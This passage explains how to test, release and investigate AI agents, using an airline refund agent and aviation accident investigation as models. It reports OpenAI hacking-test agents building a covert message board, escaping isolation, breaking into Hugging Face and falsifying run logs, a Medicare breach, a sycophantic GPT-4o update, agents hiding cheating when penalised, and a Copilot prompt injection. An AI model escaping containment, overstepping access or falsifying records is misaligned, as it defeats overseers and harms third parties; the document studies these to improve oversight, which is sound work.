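Using recent incidents keeps the tests close to current conditions. But the incidents change each night, so a lower score may only mean that they were harder. A team that wants to compare versions should run both on the same night's incidents, or keep a fixed set of cases alongside the changing one.

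### Regressions that passed the tests

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. One probable cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have caused the problem together. Testing each change separately would therefore not have been enough without also testing them together.

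The update did well in the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured flattery. OpenAI released the update because of the good test results and user response, which it later called the wrong decision. By Sunday the 27th it had noticed the problem, and that night it changed the prompt to reduce it. On Monday it began fully restoring the older version, which took about 24 hours.

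The user trial was arguably worse than no evidence, because people tend to like being flattered. The airline could make the same mistake by judging a new refund agent on customer satisfaction, because an agent that gave customers refunds they weren't owed would score very well.

Anthropic's problems with Claude Code in March and April 2026 had three separate causes. The first was that Anthropic had lowered the default amount of thinking to make the agent faster, and users noticed that it seemed less intelligent. The second was the limit on words. The third was a bug in a change meant to clear old reasoning from a session once, after the user had been away for over an hour. The bug instead cleared the agent's earlier reasoning at every later turn, so the agent forgot why it was doing things and repeated itself.

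That bug passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated change to the display hid it in most of the staff's sessions. The word limit had passed several weeks of testing. One test showed a 3% drop only after engineers removed the prompt's lines one by one and ran a broader set of tests. Anthropic now plans to run a broad suite for every change to the prompt and to have more of its staff use the exact version customers get.

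Complaints don't always mean there has been a regression. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports on an investigation of complaints about OpenAI's programming agent, Codex. The team found no single large cause, but it did find slightly worse results on some older hardware and a bug that made answers switch language in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Users were also having more conversations long enough that the agent had to summarise them along the way, which lowers its accuracy. The team tested two months of prompt changes and found that they had not contributed. A team that keeps a record of each version can test past changes and rule them out in this way, instead of undoing every recent change.

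### Releasing in stages

No test catches every regression, so software companies expose a new version to real use gradually. They may start with shadow running, in which the new version receives copies of live requests but its actions have no effect. The airline would send each request to both versions, let only the current one act, and treat the new one's payments and cancellations as dry runs. At 2,000 requests a day, it would collect 785 paired cases in under ten hours. Clerks would have to judge only the cases where the two versions decided differently, perhaps 31 of the 785.

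Shadow running can't show how customers would respond to a new version. If the new version asks for a booking reference that the old one didn't, nobody answers. Shadow running works best for single decisions, like the replayed ChatGPT replies that Williams and colleagues used for their forecasts. For GPT-5.4, they correctly forecast the direction of change 92% of the time when the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed at least 1.5-fold after release. Smaller changes are harder to forecast.

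In the next stage, often called a canary, the new version handles a small share of real traffic. At 1%, the refund agent's canary would get 20 requests a day. If the new version failed on half of them, clerks would notice by the evening. But detecting a fall from 95% to 93% would take about 1,000 requests, even with plenty of data on the old version. That would take 50 days at 1% of traffic and about five days at 10%. Anthropic also deploys changes to small canary groups, but all three of its 2025 bugs got past them, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

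The airline can increase the share in steps, for example 1% for a day, 10% for a week and then everyone. It should assign each customer, rather than each request, to a version, so that a customer who writes twice doesn't get two different policies.

It should also decide beforehand what will trigger a return to the old version, and have software make the switch. At 10% of traffic, the canary handles 200 requests a day, and an agent that just meets the first target makes about one wrong decision a day. If the rule is to roll back after five wrong decisions in a day, such an agent would trigger it by chance on about one day in 270, while an agent that was wrong 5% of the time would trigger it on 97% of days. But someone has to find the wrong decisions, and checking all 200 at five minutes each would take clerks almost 17 hours a day. Software can monitor signals that are easier to measure,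 such as timeouts, refused tool calls and the total paid in refunds each hour, but an agent can make many wrong decisions without changing any of these much.

Rolling back also requires the old version to be available. The airline should keep the old prompt with the old model, since a prompt written for one model may work badly with another. It should also find out when the supplier will withdraw the old model. Rolling back prevents further wrong refunds but doesn't recover the ones already paid.

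### Error budgets

Site reliability engineers use an error budget to decide how much damage from new releases is acceptable. The budget is the amount of failure a service may have in a period before new releases must stop. A target of 99.9% over 30 days allows 0.1% failure, or about 43 minutes of downtime. The refund agent handles 60,000 requests in that time, so the same target would allow 60 failures, which might suit requests that time out or get no answer. The airline's target for wrong refund decisions is looser, at one in 200, and allows 300.

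The error budget settles the argument between people who want to release new features and people who want the service to stay up. The team may take risks until the budget is used up, and then it works on reliability until the reliability measurements recover. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that Google also considers the state of the budget when it assesses the risk of an action an agent proposes.

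Suppose the refund agent normally makes 180 wrong decisions in 30 days, which leaves 120 for experiments. A new version that is wrong 5% of the time would use up those 120 in just over a day if every customer got it, but would take almost two weeks in a canary release with 10% of the traffic.

An error budget works for wrong refunds because each one costs about $200 and the airline can correct it. Wrong refunds are also similar to one another and frequent enough for the count to give a warning before the budget runs out. Mass cancellations are neither similar nor frequent. At a limit of one in 10 million requests, the 30-day budget is 0.006 of an event. The count will stay at zero for years whether or not the agent is safe, so a team that treated the zero as unused budget could take more risks without evidence that the agent was safe. The first mass cancellation would use up about 14 years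 of budget, and a freeze on releases would come too late to help the passengers affected.

Data leaks have a similar problem. The budget allows 0.6 leaks in 30 days, so a single leak exceeds it, and stopping releases afterwards does not help the customer whose itinerary someone else has read.

For these failures, the airline needs conditions that every release must meet, regardless of how well the past month went. Before a new version serves customers, the access rule and the cancellation limit must block the planted attempts to break them. The airline can also set a budget for attempted forbidden cancellations, which happen more often than the disaster itself. Its calculation for mass cancellations assumed that the agent attempts a forbidden cancellation at most once in 10,000 requests, or about six times in 30 days. If the scaffold blocks 20 attempts in the first month after a release,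 the airline should withdraw the release even though no customer has lost a booking, because the assumption no longer holds.

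## Reporting and investigating incidents

The airline can't learn much about mass cancellations from its own record, because it expects only one in 14 years. It has to learn from smaller mishaps, near misses (events that could have caused harm but didn't) and other companies' failures, as aviation has done for decades.

### How aviation learns from accidents

After a serious air accident, a public body such as France's BEA or the American National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates. These bodies are separate from the regulator, whose decisions may have contributed to the accident. Their investigators have a legal right to examine the wreckage, maintenance records and flight recorders, and can publish without the airline's consent. They rely on the manufacturer's engineers to explain the aircraft, but the manufacturer can't decide what the investigators examine.

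Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention states that the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. American law keeps the NTSB's conclusions about the cause out of lawsuits for damages, although lawyers can use the facts the board collected. People have less reason to hide a mistake if nobody can use the board's conclusions against them in a lawsuit.

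The best evidence often comes from the two flight recorders. One stores readings such as speed, altitude and control positions, and the other stores cockpit sound. The recorders of Air France 447 lay on the Atlantic seabed for almost two years. Until search teams recovered them, investigators knew from the aircraft's automatic messages that its speed readings had failed, but not why the crew had lost control.

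Aviation also collects near misses. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low they could fly once a controller had cleared them to approach. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's.

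The FAA set up a scheme for reporting near misses, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences. So since 1976 NASA, which can't punish them, has run it as the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA removes names before it shares a report. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. ASRS has received about two million reports. A single report can reveal a hazard, but the reports can't show how often something happens, because pilots choose what to report.

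### Blameless reviews and the single root cause

Blameless reviews in software follow the same reasoning. The written record normally includes a timeline, the effects on users, the contributing conditions, and a list of fixes with a person responsible for each. If an engineer at the airline switched off the cancellation limit during a storm and forgot to switch it back on, one fix might be an alarm that sounds whenever the limit is off.

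Many reviews end by naming one root cause, which the reviewers find by repeatedly asking "why?". Critics of root-cause analysis argue that this "root" is often just the place where the reviewers stopped asking. Suppose the refund agent pays $200 to a customer whose flight left on time. The flight-status tool had timed out, and the scaffold had turned the timeout into an empty result, so the agent relied on the customer's statement that the airline had cancelled the flight. An engineer who stops there will repair the scaffold. Another might ask why the prompt doesn't mention missing flight statuses, or why the payment tool accepts a refund without one.

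With an agent, the easiest place to stop is "the model made a mistake". That explains about as much as "pilot error" does.

### Investigating one wrong refund

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose a framework that makes it harder to stop there. They sort causes into three groups:

- System factors are choices in development that stay the same from one use to the next. They include the training data, the learning methods, the standing prompt and the scaffold.
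- Contextual factors are the conditions of the particular task, such as unclear instructions, a broken tool or false information.
- Cognitive errors are flaws in what the agent did with its inputs. It may overlook something, misunderstand it, choose badly or carry out a good choice badly.

Cognitive errors come last in the chain and arise from the other two groups. Ezell and colleagues use the term only to describe behaviour, and don't assume that an agent thinks like a person. They also list the records an investigator needs to test each kind of cause. For the wrong refund, the list might look like this:

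| Group | Possible cause | Record that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| System | The scaffold turned a timeout into an empty result | Log of what the tool returned and what the model received |
| System | The prompt doesn't cover a missing flight status | The exact prompt in use that day, and its history of changes |
| Contextual | The flight-status service was overloaded | The tool's error log, with times |
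| Contextual | The customer named the wrong flight | Her message and the booking record |
| Cognitive | The model treated the empty result as confirmation | The model's written reasoning and its next tool call |
| Cognitive | The model noted that the status was missing and paid anyway | The same |

The two cognitive errors lead to the same $200 payment but need different fixes. A clearer error message may prevent the misunderstanding, but an agent that identifies the status as missing and pays anyway needs a coded rule that blocks the payment.

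The airline can then repeat the accident, which no air accident investigator can do. Suppose it replays the request 20 times in a copy of the booking system, with the tool timing out each time, and the agent pays wrongly in 12 runs. In further sets of 20 runs, the agent pays wrongly three times with a clear error message, four times with an extra line in the prompt, and never with both changes (all figures are invented). Both changes evidently help, but 20 runs without a wrong payment only rule out a failure rate above about 14%, so the airline should add the coded rule as well.

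Replaying an incident faithfully requires the same model, prompt, tools and settings, so Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep records of all four. An airline that rents its model still can't examine the training data, so it has to ask the supplier about causes in that data.

Outsiders usually have much less information about an incident. In 2025, researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft's 365 Copilot reveal private data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the public reports whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the instructions from the user's requests, or had identified them as malicious and followed them anyway.

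### How far to trust the agent's own account

Most agents write out some reasoning before they act, and investigators usually read it first. It can be very revealing, since some models have written openly about cheating on a test before doing it. But Ezell and colleagues warn that the written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced the action. They also cite a finding that penalising a model for writing about cheating can teach it to hide the behaviour. The airline should therefore treat the reasoning like a witness statement, which is useful evidence but may be wrong. If the agent wrote "no status, so the flight must be cancelled", that is a good hypothesis to test with the replays.

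Reading the records takes a long time, so companies want software to do it. On Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of failure records from 127 multi-agent systems, the best automated method identified the agent responsible in about 54% of cases, but the step where the decisive error occurred in only 14%. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the airline should measure its own tool's accuracy. It could plant a known fault at a known step in each of 100 recorded requests and count how often the tool finds it.

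### The warnings before the Hugging Face incident

The largest investigation of an agent incident so far concerns events at OpenAI in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, in an environment that was supposed to isolate them. While trying to get a passing score, the agents found ways to communicate with one another, reached the internet and broke into parts of the systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

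OpenAI had several chances to notice earlier, according to the technical report that OpenAI published in August:

- **Around 26 May.** An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June.** A security monitor raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to the hacking test and found the message board, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop.
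- **5 July.** After a shared software service crashed, responders found that someone had taken control of it. They took it offline, closed the route the agents had used and rebuilt it. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had reached the internet through another flaw.
- **11 to 13 July.** The agents broke into Hugging Face.
- **16 and 17 July.** Hugging Face announced that it had had a security incident. OpenAI got in touch as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected.
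- **19 to 21 July.** A new alert led OpenAI to stop the tests. The next day it found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and realised that its own agents were probably the attackers. It told the public a day later.

People inside OpenAI knew about the message board for more than six weeks before the attack. Yet even on 5 July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know how significant it was. United's warning similarly failed to reach TWA's pilots, but at OpenAI the information had to travel only within one company.

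In a blameless review, investigators would ask why letting the test continue on 27 June seemed reasonable. One plausible answer is that people expect suspicious network activity during a hacking test. The repair on 5 July was also reasonable, but it addressed the software flaw, not the agents' reasons for looking for one. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved in OpenAI's own trials, and some of those were probably impossible. These 198 tasks were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board.

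OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity by default if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but the evidence is fairly weak because OpenAI expanded the monitoring after learning what the agents had done.

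Automated monitors also miss many ordinary failures. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. The airline should therefore give customers and clerks an easy way to report a strange decision, and have someone read the reports every day.

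### Three investigators and six days

OpenAI invited outsiders to examine the agents' behaviour. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at its offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is unusually open about the limits of this work, and most of those limits would be strange in an air accident investigation:

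| | Air accident | Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the investigators | The state | OpenAI |
| What they may examine | Whatever they consider relevant | Seven agreed questions about 26 June to 13 July |
| Access to evidence | A legal right | Data that OpenAI supplied, much of it on request |
| Time | Often a year or more | Six days on site, with a report four weeks after the agreement |
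| Who controls publication | The investigating body | OpenAI could remove non-public information |

The investigation covered a period that excluded the first warning in May and the alert on 19 July. It also didn't address how the behaviour had arisen in training, how well the safeguards had worked or how OpenAI had handled its own inquiry. An air accident report would normally cover the equivalent of all three questions. The investigators couldn't run the model most involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it and locked it away. This was a sensible precaution, but it prevented the replays that make agent failures easier to study than air crashes.

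OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit. For the first two visits, it gave the investigators about 285 records of agents' runs, selected by searching for signs of the break-in. On the last visit, it gave them a much fuller set of 1,196. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) quotes Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote that the investigators' understanding of the events "shifted greatly" at that point. If the visit had lasted only two days, the investigators would probably have published a misleading account.

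Many of the records were far too long for the three investigators to read, so they used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident. The copies wrote well over 1,000 pages of analysis. One missed a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about, and one summary didn't make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that nobody could have covered so much material in the time available without AI.

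In about 7% of the records, agents had falsified some entries about which commands they had run. The investigators found only small experiments that were easy to spot, but couldn't rule out better forgeries. A flight recorder's readings don't depend on what the pilot writes down. The airline's scaffold should likewise record each tool call itself, somewhere the agent can't reach.

OpenAI deserves credit for inviting outside investigators and for giving them more data when they asked. The investigators took no payment except about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models, and they reported that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions without the report saying so. But they also admitted they knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting anyone. NTSB investigators don't have this worry, because an airline can't refuse an investigation.

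Jackson and Ford object that the company with the most to lose decided who investigated and what they saw. This criticism seems right, even though the investigators appear to have worked honestly and carefully. METR wants future investigators to have much deeper access. According to The Decoder, that includes searching the training data for similar incidents and, ideally, removing parts of the data to see how the behaviour changes.

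*Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in November on a bill in the US Congress that might eventually provide some of this. Whether the board can compel companies to hand over evidence will matter most. An earlier American board for cyber incidents, which began work in 2022, had no such power, and the government dismissed its members in January 2025.

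### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent whose task was to research medical spending broke into a statistics website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved some data that was not public. The government said that this included no personal information, so the direct harm was small. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from documents released to parliament:

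| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the breach internally by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw | 88 |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office heard about the incident nine days after the email. Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reports his complaint that OpenAI had taken "way too long". The agent did little damage, but the delay mattered because for 83 days the website had a flaw that its owner didn't know about, and anyone else who found it could have used it.

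A deadline would have removed only part of this delay. If OpenAI had been given 15 days from 12 August, the email would have arrived two weeks sooner. But up to 54 days passed before OpenAI recorded the breach, and a deadline that starts at discovery doesn't shorten that. Similarly, according to Hoefer, an Anthropic model sent the false murder tip to the police in Philadelphia in July, Anthropic detected it in late September and the police heard in early October. Better monitoring would have saved far more time in that case than faster reporting.

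### The new reporting rules

In September, OpenAI announced its own procedure for disclosing such cases. Fried and Sabin report that any employee can flag one. Employees who think a case should be public can appeal to senior leaders if someone overrules them. OpenAI will publish a case within six business days if it is ready, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases that involve other organisations will generally take longer, and the Medicare breach might well have been one of these. OpenAI should at least warn the owner of a breached system privately long before it finishes a public report.

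The laws set firmer deadlines but cover a narrower range of incidents. Sidhu and colleagues compare the definitions. New York's law takes effect in January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives its deadline as 72 hours.

| Law | What a company must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Mainly death or injury from stolen or uncontrolled models, catastrophic harm, and some deception of the developer by its model | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
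| New York, RAISE Act | The same as California | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |

The Medicare breach injured nobody and disrupted little, so it probably falls outside all three. The EU also has a code of practice, signed by OpenAI, that sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that another OpenAI incident, in which a German wiki filled up with agents, fits neither category well.

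In October, the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published broader but voluntary guidance. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. Hoefer notes that this definition applies whether or not anyone outside the company is affected, and that the agencies also want to hear about near misses. The agencies advise companies to verify and strengthen containment before they restart an agent. When OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July, the known route was closed but another was open.

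Few of these rules apply to the refund agent. A fraudster's prompt injection isn't a control incident, because the guidance excludes actions that an attacker directed. An ordinary $200 mistake isn't one either. But if the agent leaked a European customer's itinerary by email, the airline would normally have 72 hours to tell the data protection authority, just as it would if a clerk had sent the email.

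### Where aviation's methods fit poorly

Aviation has an agreed definition of an accident, but AI doesn't. Sidhu and colleagues found that some definitions require actual harm, while others include events that nearly caused it. They also found no widely used system for collecting near misses. Part of such a system would be easier to build for agents than for pilots, because a scaffold can record every blocked tool call and an agent doesn't need a promise of immunity. However, the people who chose the agent's limits might need one. Hoefer warns that a candid report of what engineers knew, and when, is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to other engineers. A law like the American one that bars the use of NTSB reports in civil damages suits could help, provided that victims could still obtain the underlying facts.

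Counting incidents is also difficult. If the day-first date fault makes the refund agent refuse 40 customers in a month, the airline should record both the 40 failures and the one fault. The number of failures shows how much harm was done, and the number of faults shows how many repairs are needed. Published lists of AI incidents mix the two. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's disclosure page had 19 incidents by mid-October, most of them from May or June. If the Hugging Face attack counts as one incident, the total doesn't reflect the roughly 700 agents that joined it.

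A failure rate also requires a measure of exposure, such as the number of departures in aviation. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review of "billions" of agent runs. Dividing the 19 published cases by even one billion runs gives about one in 53 million, but that figure would be meaningless, because OpenAI could find only the problems it knew to look for and chose which cases to publish. Other developers would have to publish comparable totals before anyone could say whose agents misbehave more often. The airline can calculate a better rate for its own agent because it knows how many requests and tool calls the agent handles.

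Keeping detailed records also conflicts with protecting customers' privacy. The refund agent's logs contain travel plans, payment details and sometimes medical certificates. But a company that deleted all its logs after 30 days would have had nothing to examine when OpenAI recorded the Medicare breach. Ezell and colleagues recommend a standard retention period that a company can extend when it suspects an incident, and longer storage for riskier tasks. The airline could delete medical certificates early and keep the record of tool calls for a year, with customers' names stored separately. Storage space would not be a problem, since even a year of complete logs would take up only 146 gigabytes at 200 kilobytes per request (an invented figure).

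Some customers ask AI developers to store none of their data. OpenAI can still alert such a customer to a possible problem, but the alert may not include a reason. The customer then has to work out what happened from its own logs, if it kept any.

Finally, an investigation may finish after the model involved has been retired. The final report on Air France 447 came out three years after the crash, when airlines were still flying the same type of aircraft. An airline that replaces its AI model every six months would be on its seventh by then. Findings about how one model behaves will date quickly, but findings about the scaffold, the permissions and the people on call should last longer. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys and code that the earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain control of the same service. Replacing the model would not have removed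 that danger, because the keys and code were still there.
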